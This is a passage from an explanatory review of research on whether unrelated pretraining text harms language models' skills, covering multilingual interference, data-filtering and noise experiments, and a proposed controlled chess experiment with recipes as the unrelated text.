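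A score of zero thus means that, with the same target data, adding the other text makes no difference. The monolingual models also used the same multilingual vocabulary as the bilingual ones, which matters because a vocabulary built for hundreds of languages worsens performance even in a model trained on only one.

The published matrix covers 38 languages, or 1,444 combinations of a source and a target language. Longpre and colleagues measured only about 90 of them directly, by pairing ten widely used languages. They estimated the rest with less compute, by taking a model trained on 420 languages, training it further on one language and measuring how its loss changed in the others. When checked against the measured pairs, the estimates accounted for 85% of the variation in scores.

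Pairs with the same script had an average score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for pairs with different scripts, so sharing a script goes with better transfer. Sharing a language family had a smaller effect in the same direction. The formula for converting scores into amounts of text may not apply to these averages, because the paper calls the matrix "normalized" without defining the term. English was among the five best partners for 19 of 30 languages, perhaps because its web text is plentiful and varied.

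Transfer often went one way. Across all pairs, how much language A helped B was almost unrelated to how much B helped A (correlation −0.11). Alastruey and colleagues also found asymmetric effects. If subjects behave like languages, testing whether training on recipes harms a model's skill at chess won't show whether training on chess harms its skill with recipes.

### A law for the number of languages

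Longpre and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of up to 50 languages, with an equal share for each. They describe the loss in one language as

*L* = *L*_∞ + *A* · *K*^φ / *N*^α + *B* · *K*^ψ / *D*^β

Here *K* is the number of languages, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of training tokens in the language being tested. *L*_∞ is the loss that would remain no matter how large the model and its training set were. The second term is the loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the loss from limited text in that language. *A*, *B*, α and β are constants.

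The fitted value of φ is positive (0.11), so a model of a given size does worse as it learns more languages. The fitted value of ψ is negative (−0.04), which means that text in other languages partly substitutes for text in the target language.

Suppose the number of languages doubles while the model's size and the amount of text in each language stay the same. The size term rises by 7.9%, since 2^0.11 is 1.079, and the data term falls by 2.7%, since 2^(−0.04) is 0.973. The total loss rises unless the data term is at least about three times as large as the size term. According to the law, the same added languages harm a small model that has plenty of target text and help a large model that has little. Shaham and colleagues saw this pattern in translation, and so did Hernandez and colleagues when they trained models on English before Python.

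A developer can offset the harm with a larger model. *ATLAS*, a short account of the same study (Longpre and Ebrahimi, 2026), recommends using a model 1.18 times as large and 1.66 times as much text in total to cover twice as many languages without raising the loss in any of them. Each language then has 83% as much text as before. The training takes 1.18 × 1.66 = 1.96 times as much compute, about the same as training the original model plus a second one of the same size for the new languages. By this measure, the harm and the help from sharing one model nearly cancel out.

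The fitted law attributes the whole effect to the number of languages, but the kind of language changed too. The smallest mixtures contained four widely used languages, while the largest also included languages with little text, such as Ewe and Samoan. The law also doesn't account for the repetition of scarce text. In the study's most striking comparison, the number of languages affected the loss far more than model size or length of training did. However, that comparison held the total number of tokens fixed, so adding a language reduced the amount of text in each of the others.

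*Scaling Laws for Multilingual Language Models*, by He, Benhaim and colleagues, proposes a simpler rule, that the loss in a language family depends only on that family's share of the training text. If this were exactly right, other families would affect the loss only by taking up training share. Longpre and colleagues tested this kind of formula on their own runs, and it accounted for 67% of the variation in loss. A version of their own formula that counted only text in the target language did about as well, at 70%. Adding a term for all other text raised the figure to 98%. For new kinds of mixture, however, this version accounted for only 66% of the variation, or 82% when it also gave separate weights to the three languages that most often accompanied the target. So other languages affect the loss, and the effect depends on which languages they are.

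### Is the number of languages to blame?

Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, argue that interference between languages comes from models' limited capacity and the noisy text available in rare languages, rather than from the number of languages itself.

The researchers' clearest evidence comes from models with 1.1 billion and 3 billion parameters trained on 30 languages. When the total was fixed at 100 billion tokens, the smaller model's loss in the non-English languages stayed fairly stable until English made up about 40% of the text, and then rose. In a second set of runs, the researchers kept 90 billion tokens of the other languages and added up to 135 billion tokens of English, which brought English to 60% of the text. The loss in the other languages barely changed, so the harm in the first set of runs came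 from having less text in those languages, not from the English itself.

They then increased the number of languages from 25 to 400 in models with 3 billion weights, always with 40 billion tokens of English out of 100 billion. They did this once with the other languages in their natural proportions and once with a temperature of 3.3, which gives rare languages a larger share. These are the results in English:

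| Languages | Loss, natural shares | Loss, temperature 3.3 | Test score, natural shares (%) | Test score, temperature 3.3 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.678 | 2.675 | 50.1 | 43.2 |
| 50 | 2.678 | 2.681 | 49.4 | 43.8 |
| 100 | 2.682 | 2.687 | 49.3 | 43.8 |
| 200 | 2.680 | 2.696 | 49.1 | 42.4 |
| 400 | 2.678 | 2.707 | 49.6 | 42.1 |

With natural shares, going from 25 to 400 languages made no difference. But the 375 added languages were the rarest, so they probably supplied little of the text and barely changed the training mixture. With the higher temperature, the loss in English rose by 1.2%. Foroutan and colleagues attribute such increases to noisy text in rare languages. The higher temperature may instead have reduced the share of German and French text, which they say helps with English. In that case, the increase would reflect less help from those languages rather than more interference.

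Test scores were 5 to 8 points lower at the higher temperature, even though the models had seen the same amount of English and, with 25 languages, had almost the same loss. The choice of other text can evidently change a model's abilities while barely changing its average loss.

The order of the languages had little lasting effect. Some runs began with English or four major languages and added the rest later. Each time new languages were added, the loss in the earlier ones rose and then recovered. By the end, the languages added last had about the same loss as in a model trained on all the languages from the start. Yang and colleagues found much larger effects of order in reinforcement learning, but they stopped training on the first subject when the second began, whereas these runs kept the earlier languages in the mix.

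Two newer studies found that adding languages hurts performance. In *Scaling Multilingual Pretraining of Pixel Language Models*, Kesen, Kunz and colleagues (2026) trained models that read text as images, each with 86 million weights, on 4, 8 and 16 languages. They kept the amount of text per language and the number of passes through it the same. Going from 4 to 16 languages lowered results in the original four on all five kinds of test. Adding languages in the Latin script hurt performance about as much as adding languages in new scripts. Competition for places in a vocabulary can't be the cause, because these models have no vocabulary of tokens. However, to keep exposure equal, Kesen and colleagues used larger batches and larger training steps for the bigger mixtures, which may also have affected the results.

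The second study, *The Curse of Multilinguality in Lexical Normalization* (2026), concerns a narrower task, turning informal spellings into standard ones. Its models did best with two or three languages on average. With 12 languages, performance had fallen by about 40% when the training set grew with each language, and by about 52% when its total size was fixed. A shortage of data therefore explains only part of the decline. The study doesn't separate the effects of limited capacity from those of interference between the languages' internal representations.

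These results conflict less than the papers' titles suggest. Kesen and colleagues' small models performed worse when each new language had as much training text as the old ones. But a model with 307 million weights, trained on all 16 languages, did better in the original four than the small model trained on only those four. Foroutan and colleagues' models were larger still. Their results rule out a large effect of English on the other languages at that size, but they are weaker evidence about adding substantial amounts of text in hundreds of languages.

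### How much room a new language needs

A theorem from August 2026 shows that one kind of capacity should hardly ever run out. Bafna, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *There Is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality for Embedding Space Structure*, consider embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words or texts. They set three requirements for a space with many languages:

- Within every language, similarities between concepts must have the same order as in a good monolingual space.
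- A word must be closer to its translations than to any word for a different concept.
- No two words may be too close to tell apart.

They prove that the smallest number of dimensions that meets these requirements grows only logarithmically with the number of languages, so each doubling of the number of languages adds roughly the same number of dimensions.

The proof builds such a space by joining two lists, *z* for the concept and *u* for the language. If both have length 1, the cosine between concept *c* in language *l* and concept *d* in language *m* is

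½ · cos(*z*_c, *z*_d) + ½ · cos(*u*_l, *u*_m)

Within one language, the cosine between languages is always 1, so concepts keep the same order of similarity. Suppose the cosine between different concepts is at most 0.7 and the cosine between different languages is at least 0.8. A word then has a cosine of at least 0.9 with its translations and at most 0.85 with words for other concepts. The languages only need directions that are close together but still distinguishable. The number of such directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which is also what makes superposition possible. Bafna and colleagues show that 30 extra dimensions can be enough for 7,000 languages.

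The theorem is about how a model could arrange its representations, but training may not produce that arrangement. The theorem also doesn't cover the weights a model needs for each language's words, grammar and facts. It is therefore compatible with Foroutan and colleagues' explanation that models have a limited ability to absorb text.

Bafna and colleagues trained small four-layer models on 10 to 100 languages. They varied three things on which earlier studies had differed: whether total training grew with the number of languages, whether all languages got equal shares, and whether the test covered all languages or only the first ten. In four of the eight combinations, the embeddings got worse by every measure as the number of languages grew. In the other four, the tested languages had generally kept plenty of text. When the first ten languages kept the same amount of text and the rest were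 added in realistic proportions, the embeddings for those ten stayed roughly as good. However, realistic proportions meant that the rarer languages added little text, as in Foroutan and colleagues' runs.

### From languages to subjects

Texts in different languages can share knowledge, while texts on different subjects in the same language share mostly grammar and common words. For example, an English and a French encyclopedia describe many of the same things in different words and grammar, whereas an English chess book and an English cookbook have very little knowledge in common. French text may even contain chess lessons, which would make it related to English chess text.

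This difference makes the theorem a poor guide to adding new subjects. It assumes that all languages express one fixed set of concepts, so a new language needs only a marker. Cookery has concepts that a chess model lacks, and these need additional capacity. Bafna and colleagues note that concepts specific to one language would also increase the capacity required.

Shared words and grammar should reduce the harm. Longpre and colleagues found that sharing a script was the best predictor of good transfer, and they suggest that shared pieces of words are a main reason. In *False Friends Are Not Foes* (2025), Kallini, Jurafsky and colleagues tested this more directly by training bilingual models with different amounts of vocabulary overlap. Models with shared tokens did better on inference and question answering than models with separate vocabularies, and more overlap generally helped more.

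Even false friends, words that look the same in two languages but differ in meaning, need not do harm. An example is "brand", which means "fire" in Dutch. In *Is Cross-Lingual Transfer in Bilingual Models Human-Like?* (2026), a model trained on Dutch and English processed false friends more easily when both languages used the same embedding for them. The reason is unclear. The same may be true of a word like "fork", which has different meanings in chess and cookery, although the speech models did confuse the sounds of two languages.

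However, the help from shared grammar may run out early, since general web pages soon stopped helping Wang, Mittal and colleagues' small GPT-2 with mathematical text. Text in another language can help for longer because it keeps supplying facts and ideas that apply in both languages. The negative value of ψ may therefore be too optimistic for unrelated subjects.

A narrow subject also resembles a language with little text, where skill seems to depend more on the model's size. Paudel, Ginn and colleagues (2026), in *Speculative Decoding and the Curse of Multilinguality*, compared small and large models from the same families in 13 languages. The small models' predictions tended to differ more from the large models' in languages with less text. The correlation was moderate, and the languages differed in other ways, such as the complexity of their word forms.

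An average over a whole language can also hide a failure to learn rare facts. Foroutan and colleagues' runs with added English are good evidence that unrelated text need not damage broad skill in a language, but a model could still have become worse at chess problems in Polish without any visible change in its loss on Polish text.

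## Whether the harm shrinks as models and compute grow

In translation, adding the same languages harmed small models but helped a larger one. If unrelated text generally has these effects, interference is mainly a problem for small or briefly trained models.

The strongest evidence for this view comes from *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026), which examines whether web text needs filtering at all. Developers usually discard most of the web text they collect. *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data* (2026) reports that low-quality web text contains more templated listings, repeated boilerplate and advertising fragments than the rest, and that earlier studies found such text can weaken pretraining.

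### Unfiltered web text against five filters

Mohri and colleagues drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion weights. They also made five filtered versions of the smallest sample:

| Filter | What it keeps | Tokens left (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two very common English words, such as "the" | 50.4 |
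| Repetition | Pages without many duplicate lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3 |
| English | Pages that a classifier recognises as English | 28.2 |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass these three filters and similar ones | 13 |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that also pass a quality classifier, without duplicates | 2.1 |

They wanted to know the best result each dataset could give, however much compute it took. For each dataset, they varied the model's size and the length of training, often repeating the same text many times. They then measured the loss on three other collections: cleaned web pages, educational web pages and artificial texts.

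With 15 million weights, models trained on the unfiltered sample did worse than those trained on the first four filtered versions, and seemed unlikely ever to catch up. With 330 million weights or more, models trained on the unfiltered sample overtook those trained on all five filtered versions after enough training. A model with a billion weights reached the lowest loss, 3.37, on unfiltered text. Three question-answering tests showed roughly the same trend, with more noise.

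This comparison nearly holds the target data fixed, because the unfiltered sample contains everything in each filtered version plus the text that the filter removed. However, each model trained until more training stopped helping, so the number of passes through the text that the filter kept could differ. Some of the removed text was also useful. The English filter discarded 72% of the tokens, presumably mostly in other languages, and large models trained with them still became better at predicting English.

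The filtered versions were also very small. DCLM-Baseline left only about 14 million tokens, so Mohri and colleagues repeated that comparison with 100 million. Models trained on the unfiltered sample still did better when they were large enough and trained for long enough. When good text is scarce, new low-quality text can evidently help more than another pass through the good text. This fits DatologyAI's finding that general text kept models from memorising a small music collection.

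### Junk added on purpose

Mohri and colleagues then added two kinds of junk to the 670-million-token sample. One was random strings made from 10,000 invented words of three to eight random letters. The other was web pages from outside the sample with their words shuffled, in amounts up to eight times the sample's size.

The model with 15 million weights did worse when trained with the junk text. At 330 million weights, the models trained on mixtures with shuffled pages overtook the one trained on the ordinary sample after about 11 billion tokens, except for the model trained on the largest mixture. That model was still improving when the researchers stopped at 100 billion tokens. With random strings, the gap narrowed as models grew, and a small amount (20% of the sample) even helped.

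Shuffled pages still contain information. A page about France will contain "France" and "Paris" whatever the word order, and the model hadn't seen these pages before. The gain therefore shows that a larger model can learn from very poor text, not that it benefits from text that contains nothing useful to learn. The random strings test that better, and with them the larger models mostly just came closer to the results without junk.

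Pure noise can do little harm even in a small model. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights on web text mixed with random tokens. The loss on clean text rose by 0.2% when noise made up 5% of the training data, and by about 1% when it made up 20%. All models trained for the same number of steps, so those with noise also saw less real text, and the increase in loss was even smaller when the researchers adjusted for this. In a model with 774 million weights, 5% noise raised the loss from 2.82 to 2.83.

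Their explanation starts from the assumption that noise and real text never begin the same way, so a model can always tell which one it is reading. It could then learn to handle the noise separately, but random tokens are unpredictable and offer almost nothing to learn. Write *p*_c and *p*_n for the probabilities that a model trained on clean text typically gives to the right token in clean text and in noise. Suppose that adapting to the noise lowers *p*_c by *k* times as much as it raises *p*_n. Adapting then reduces the total loss only if the share of noise is above

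*k* · *p*_n / (*p*_c + *k* · *p*_n)

A loss of 2.9 on clean text corresponds to a *p*_c of 0.055. If *p*_n is 0.00002 and *k* is 1,000 (values chosen for illustration), the threshold is about 27%. Below that threshold, the best model for the mixture is also the best model for clean text. The argument applies only to the best possible model and doesn't cover how training reaches it.

Offensive text is a more realistic case, because it consists of ordinary sentences. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with a billion weights on about 20 billion tokens of clean web text. They kept that amount constant and added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum with much abusive content, up to 25% of the training data. The average score on eight general tests stayed between 51% and 52%. However, even without the posts, the models scored close to chance on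 some of these tests, so they had little skill there to lose. When 4chan posts made up 10% of the data, the loss on other web text rose slightly, from 2.60 to 2.62.

Training on 4chan posts made the models' writing more toxic, but it also made the toxicity easier to remove. On one set of prompts, the toxicity score was 41.4 for the clean model and 49.5 for the model whose training data was 10% 4chan posts. When the researchers shifted the activations slightly away from the direction that represents toxicity, the scores fell to 36.3 for the clean model and 16.3 for the other.

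Li, Chen and colleagues think that a concept gets a more distinct direction when it is common in the training text. In a tiny network with 12 patterns and only four dimensions, a rare pattern overlapped less with the others as it appeared more often. If other text makes a small target domain such as chess rarer, its concepts may therefore end up with less distinct directions. But the experiment varied how often the rare pattern appeared, and didn't test what happens when only the other text grows.

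### How much compute the whole web would need

Mohri and colleagues used samples that were tiny compared with the full crawl of 240 trillion tokens. To see how the result changes with scale, they compared unfiltered text with RefinedWeb on larger samples. With 670 million tokens, a model with a billion weights needed about one pass through the unfiltered text to do better than it did with RefinedWeb. It needed about three passes with 2 billion tokens and ten with 10 billion, so a sample 15 times as large took about 150 times as much training. A model with 80 million weights did better with unfiltered text on the smallest sample but apparently never would on the largest. Larger models needed fewer passes.

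They extended these trends to the full crawl twice, once assuming 600 tokens of training per weight, the ratio they give for DeepSeek V4, and once assuming four passes through the data. Both estimates put the crossing point near 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times the 5 × 10²⁶ or so that they estimate the largest current pretraining runs use. They also cite a forecast of runs with 10²⁹ operations by 2030.

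The projection is very rough. It extends a trend to a dataset 24,000 times as large as the largest one tested, and the two methods agree on a total of 10³⁰ operations but disagree on how to use them. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so the first method implies about 17 trillion weights and more than 40 passes through the crawl, while the second implies about 170 trillion weights and four passes.

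Filtering still helps in training today because compute is limited, so each training step on a poor page replaces a step on a better one. A same-compute comparison measures this loss, which doesn't mean that the poor page damages what the model has already learned. The experiments covered only a simple form of pretraining, in standard models without separate experts and with no fine-tuning afterwards. The web pages dated from before 2023, so they contained little text written by AI.

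### Why enough room can remove interference

To explain their results, Mohri and colleagues proved a theorem about a much simpler model, which multiplies a list of input numbers by a matrix to get a list of output numbers. Model size is represented by the matrix's rank, which is the number of independent links between inputs and outputs that the matrix can hold.

The model has to learn several tasks, each of which needs one link. The tasks' inputs are perpendicular, so the model can separate them perfectly. With rank *r*, the lowest possible average error is

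σ²_(r+1) + σ²_(r+2) + … + unavoidable noise

The σ values, ordered from largest to smallest, measure how much each independent link matters, and they depend partly on how common the tasks are. A model with rank *r* keeps the *r* most important links and loses the rest. If *r* is large enough to keep them all, the only remaining error comes from noise.

Suppose 90% of the examples are recipes and 10% are chess positions. The input has two numbers, one used only by recipes and the other only by chess. The model should copy the recipe number to the first output for recipes and the chess number to the second output for chess. If both numbers have an average square of 1 and there is no noise, σ₁² is 0.9 and σ₂² is 0.1.

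A rank-2 model copies both numbers and makes no errors, so training on recipes has no effect on its chess. A rank-1 model can copy only one of the numbers, and it gets the lowest total error by copying the recipe number. Its average error is 0.1, all of it from chess, where it always answers zero. The same rank-1 model would have made no errors if it had been trained on chess alone.

If both numbers had to go to the same output, the two tasks could share a single link, and rank 1 would be enough.

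The theorem agrees well with Gu and colleagues' knapsack account, in which a model that is too small uses all its capacity on common text and none on a rare domain. It also shows that, in this simple model, gradient descent finds the interference-free solution once the rank is at least the number of tasks. But the result assumes unlimited data and completely separable inputs, whereas real subjects share many words. It also doesn't limit how long training takes.

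### Unfamiliar text and wrong answers

Extra room can't protect a model from training text that gives wrong answers. Mohri and colleagues expect large models to tolerate text that is unlike anything in their tests, but to learn that the capital of France is Copenhagen if enough documents state it. They describe this with a model that predicts by a weighted vote among its training examples. With *s*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) for the similarity between a question *x* and example *i*, the probability of answer *y* is

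P(*y* | *x*) = Σ_{examples with answer *y*} *s*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) / Σ_{all examples} *s*(*x*, *x*ᵢ)

If 90 equally similar examples have the answer Paris and 10 have Copenhagen, Paris gets a probability of 90%. Adding a million recipes with a similarity of zero doesn't change that probability.

In this model, a filter helps only if it removes a larger share of the wrong answers than of the right ones. Removing half the Copenhagen examples raises the probability of Paris to 95%. But a strict filter that keeps only 9 Paris examples and 2 Copenhagen examples lowers that probability to 82%, even though it removes most of the wrong answers.

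The researchers made a brief check of how common such errors are. They searched the crawl for pages that matched questions from a general knowledge test and had a language model sort the pages. These are the average numbers of pages per question:

| Subject | Support the right answer | Contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
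| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

Supporting pages were at least 12 times as common in all four subjects. This may not be true where popular myths outnumber accurate accounts.

In *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data*, Peng and Jin (2025) trained GPT-2 models with 124 million weights on web text, using random tokens as some of the prediction targets. They kept the amount of correct training the same. When half of the targets were random, the loss on clean text rose from 2.87 to 3.59.

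This increase of 0.72, which Peng and Jin call modest, is close to what one would expect from a model that learned the errors perfectly. Such a model would give half of its probability to random tokens, so the right token would get half of its usual probability, which raises the loss by ln 2, or 0.69. Peng and Jin also had to use larger batches and fewer steps to keep the training stable, which may have affected the result. By the same reasoning, 20% wrong answers should raise the loss by 0.22, or about 8%, but when Ru and colleagues kept the same share of noise separate from the real text, the loss rose by about 1%.

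A model can't know whether a web page is shuffled before it sees the first word. Mohri and colleagues trained a model with 330 million weights on twice as much shuffled text as ordinary text. It predicted ordinary pages better on average than a model trained without the shuffled text, but this advantage disappeared on the first token. The researchers don't expect larger models to do better on that token, because the input doesn't contain the missing information. They consider the effect unimportant, since people seldom use a model for only a few tokens. The effect matters more for the hypothesis, because very short or ambiguous questions about a narrow subject pose a similar problem.

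### Why other experiments found much more harm

These results seem to contradict the experiments with invented biographies, in which other text cut a model's stored knowledge to one-twentieth or its recall to chance. But the experiments differ in several ways:

| | Allen-Zhu and Li | Gu and colleagues, equal biography tokens | Mohri and colleagues, added junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Small GPT-2 type | 70 million weights | 15 million to 1 billion weights |
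| Other text | Biographies in the same wording | Educational web pages | Random strings or shuffled pages |
| Use of the target text | 100 to 1,000 appearances | A few hundred appearances | Up to many passes |
| Measure | Bits of knowledge stored | Exact recall of facts | Average loss on general text |

Junk text also harmed Mohri and colleagues' smallest model, and Gu and colleagues found that larger models learned facts from mixtures in which smaller ones learned none.

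Repetition explains part of the difference. It reversed much of the harm in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment, and Mohri and colleagues trained their models for a long time. But Gu and colleagues' small model did not benefit from even 3,000 appearances at a low mixing ratio. Repetition seems to help only when the model is large enough for the mixture.

The type of junk also matters. A model can recognise random strings after a few letters, but Allen-Zhu and Li's model needed a special token to tell useful biographies from junk. Timing may matter too, because Mohri and colleagues mixed in their junk from the start of training, while the junk tweets that damaged Llama 3 came after its pretraining.

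The most important difference is probably the measure. Average loss on general text depends mostly on common words, grammar and widely useful knowledge. If a narrow domain supplies one test token in a thousand and its loss doubles from 2 to 4, the average rises by only 0.002, and an improvement of 0.01 on everything else would hide the damage. Mohri and colleagues' target was good general text, and they didn't test a narrow skill.

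A model with a lower loss can still do worse on particular tasks. Ru and colleagues trained one model with 5% ordinary noise and another with 5% noise in which the random tokens came mostly from a small part of the vocabulary. The second model had a lower loss on clean text. But when the researchers trained a simple linear classifier on each model's activations, average accuracy on four text classification tasks was 69.8% for the second model and 71.1% for the first. With a slightly more powerful classifier, the two models did about equally well, so the second model's activations still contained the information, but it was harder to read out.

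### General models that design proteins

The most advanced general models do expert work in narrow fields, which is hard to reconcile with a strong form of the hypothesis. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, describes models that design new proteins using reasoning and code. In laboratory tests, some of the designs bound to each of five target proteins.

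The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026) that GPT-6.2 designed the shapes of small proteins, and specialised models then supplied the amino acid sequences and chose which designs to test. Of 322 designs, 35 (10.9%) bound to their targets. The original paper on RFdiffusion, a model built for protein design, reported 19%, although the figures come from separate experiments. In another test, GPT-6 models rewrote the parts of six small antibodies that attach to their targets, and 128 of 182 new sequences worked.

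On MotifBench, a computer-based test of designing proteins around a given structure, GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. A newer internal OpenAI model outperformed both, with 43.7% of its designs meeting the test's requirements, compared with 27.8% of RFdiffusion's.

Training on recipes, gossip and novels evidently didn't prevent these models from learning a very specialised skill. Some of their other training probably helped. For one target, a model proposed how the two proteins might interact, then wrote and ran a program to explore suitable shapes, which it could hardly have done without having learned to program.

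But these results don't show that the unrelated text did no harm. RFdiffusion differs from a GPT-6 model in its design, its training data and probably its size, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the unrelated text. A GPT-6 model trained on the same scientific texts and code, but without the recipes and gossip, might design proteins better, worse or equally well. A very large model could lose some skill to interference and still outperform a specialist, because its size, programming ability and scientific knowledge more than make up for the loss.

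## How to test whether unrelated text harms a skill

Some small networks trained only on chess play better than the strongest chatbots. This doesn't show that other text harmed the chatbots' chess, because the two kinds of model also differ in size, in the chess data they saw and in their later training.

*Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen, 2026) reports an Elo rating for each language model, based on 32 games against chess engines of varying strength. On the Elo scale, a 400-point advantage means an expected score of about 91%. The paper's own model, QUEEN, joins a language model to a chess network called Leela.

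| Model | Training | Weights | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela | Chess only | 240 million | Above QUEEN |
| QUEEN | General text, then chess with Leela attached | 4 billion | 2697 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | General | Not published | 2201 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | General | Not published | 2071 |
| C1-4B | General text, then chess | 4 billion | Lost all 32 games |

Leela, the smallest model, plays best and was trained on no unrelated text. But it takes in the 64 squares directly and produces only moves and winning chances, so it differs from a chatbot in almost every respect. QUEEN and C1-4B are a fairer comparison. Both were built from general language models of similar size, yet QUEEN plays like a grandmaster and C1-4B lost every game, so training on general text can't explain the difference. When Bhaskar and colleagues replaced Leela with a written list of the pieces in an early version of QUEEN,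 QUEEN's rating fell from 1782 to the bottom of the scale, although the language model had been trained on the same general text in both versions.

Other comparisons have similar problems. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) rates a chess-trained Llama network at 2630 and GPT-3.5 Turbo at about 1750. It also rates another small chess model at 2000 as White but only 1301 overall, because that model lost every game as Black. A strong engine always played White in the model's training games, so a specialist's narrow data can also leave gaps in its skill.

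A model may also score poorly for reasons that have little to do with chess. In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had chatbots play an opponent that chose legal moves at random. Models without extended reasoning lost 71.9% of their games by failing to give a valid instruction in the required form, and only 2.8% by checkmate. Simon Willison (2024) reports the blogger Dynomight's finding that an older OpenAI model that simply continues text played well, while chat models played badly, apparently because the chat format interfered with their play. Better prompts restored much of GPT-4o's playing strength.

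### Seventy-five training runs

A controlled experiment holds the chess games fixed and changes only the text around them. Five conditions are enough to separate the main possibilities:

| Added to the chess games | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Nothing | The baseline |
| Chess essays | To check that the tests can detect a gain from related text |
| Recipes | To test the hypothesis |
| The same recipes with their words shuffled | To see whether harm requires sentences that make sense |
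| Random strings | To see whether text with nothing to learn does harm |

With three model sizes (for example, 10, 50 and 250 million weights) and five random seeds, this makes 5 × 3 × 5 = 75 runs. Each model would train on 5 billion tokens of chess and, except in the baseline, 45 billion tokens of other text. At six operations per weight per token, the 75 runs would take about 2 × 10²¹ operations in total, four millionths of what Mohri and colleagues estimate for one of the largest pretraining runs.

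Language models with 25 to 50 million weights can learn enough chess to be worth testing. In *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, Karvonen (2024) trained models of both sizes on 16 million games from the website Lichess. Against the weakest setting of the chess engine Stockfish, which plays at roughly 1300 Elo, the smaller model won 46% of its games and the larger won 64%.

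The closest template is Marosi and Antal's November 2026 study of what happens when training withholds a skill, *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*. They trained chess models with 9.7 million to 3 billion weights. For some models, they left the moves that answer a check out of the loss, so these models read the moves but weren't trained to predict them. They didn't test unrelated text, but many of their controls would work here too.

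Their vocabulary would not suit this test. They gave every chess move its own token, so chess and recipes would share no tokens, which would remove one way for the recipes to interfere with chess. Models that read one character at a time, as Karvonen's did, would keep the overlap. The character set has to cover the recipes as well, and the chess-only models should use the same set.

### Keeping the chess training the same

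Every model should train on the same chess games, equally often and in the same order. The simplest way is to use the same games in each batch for every model and add the other text to that batch. By step 1,000, every model has then trained on the same games, and the learning rate (the factor that sets the size of each step) is the same in every condition. If recipes had their own steps, training would take ten times as many steps, and a learning rate that falls over time would no longer be the same for the same games across conditions. Games and recipes should also be in separate sequences, so that no model processes a recipe just before a game.

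Training normally averages the loss over the batch, so adding nine recipe tokens for every chess token would shrink the chess gradient to a tenth. Giving the chess tokens the same total weight in every condition prevents this. However, Adam rescales the combined gradient, so the recipes still take up part of each step. This is a real disadvantage of sharing weights, but it may only slow learning.

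Researchers can save copies of each model during training and then train for a few more passes through the same mixture. If the model with recipes catches up with the best chess-only score, the recipes delayed the skill. If it levels off lower, they reduced what the model could learn. Researchers can also compare copies that predict ordinary chess games equally well. A model that does worse on puzzles at the same chess loss has learned a different mix of chess skills, which slow learning alone wouldn't explain.

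Each seed sets a model's starting weights and the order of its games. All five conditions should use the same five seeds, so that a lucky start helps every condition alike. The best learning rate may also differ between conditions. A few extra runs at half and double the rate would show whether an apparent loss comes from an unsuitable learning rate. Hernandez and colleagues left this question open in their comparison of English and Python.

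### Checking that the recipes are unrelated

Researchers would begin by deleting every recipe that mentions chess or contains moves such as "Nf3". But simple filters can miss a lot of relevant text. In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) tried to remove 500 facts from the Persian text they used to continue training an English model. With the full Persian text, the model picked the right answer out of five for 46.6% of the facts. Accuracy was still 40.0% after they deleted every sentence that named both a fact's subject and its answer, and it fell to 32.4% when they deleted every sentence that named the subject. The model had probably pieced facts together from neighbouring sentences.

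A model can also learn much of a skill from text that contains no examples of it. Marosi and Antal trained chess models only on games without checks. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked highest, among the legal replies, the move that was actually played 65–68% of the time, compared with 68–71% for ordinary models. They had learned from the games without checks which moves tend to be good, though they often failed to account for the check making most of those moves illegal.

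Measuring relatedness is therefore safer than judging it by reading. One could train small models on recipes, shuffled recipes and random strings, then train each briefly on the same chess data. If the recipe model learns faster than the other two, recipes teach something useful for chess. Researchers should report this positive transfer as a result, but it would not rule out using recipes, because even patterns without words helped Lee and colleagues' models learn language. The recipes should come from people, since text written by a related model can pass on skills that no reader would notice.

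### Scoring legal moves and puzzles

Researchers can give the model the opening moves of a game and add up the probabilities it assigns to all the legal next moves. (With one character per token, a move's probability is the product of the probabilities of its characters.) Adding up the probabilities is more precise than sampling one move and checking whether it is legal. It also needs no instructions or chat format, so the failures that Kolasani and colleagues saw can't occur.

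The average legal-move rate over all positions will probably be close to 100%. Karvonen's two models made legal moves 99.6% and 99.8% of the time, and *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) cites 99.11% for ChessLLM, a general language model fine-tuned on chess. When rates are this high, comparing error rates is better. ChessLLM made illegal moves more than four times as often as Karvonen's larger model, though the two models differ in too many ways to tell why. Models have more room to differ in harder positions, such as the about 7% in which the king is in check and most moves are illegal.

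The type of illegal move a model makes can show which rule it is missing. Marosi and Antal's model with 64 million weights, trained without the answers to checks, put 48% of its probability on moves that would have been legal if the king were not in check, compared with 2% for the ordinary model.

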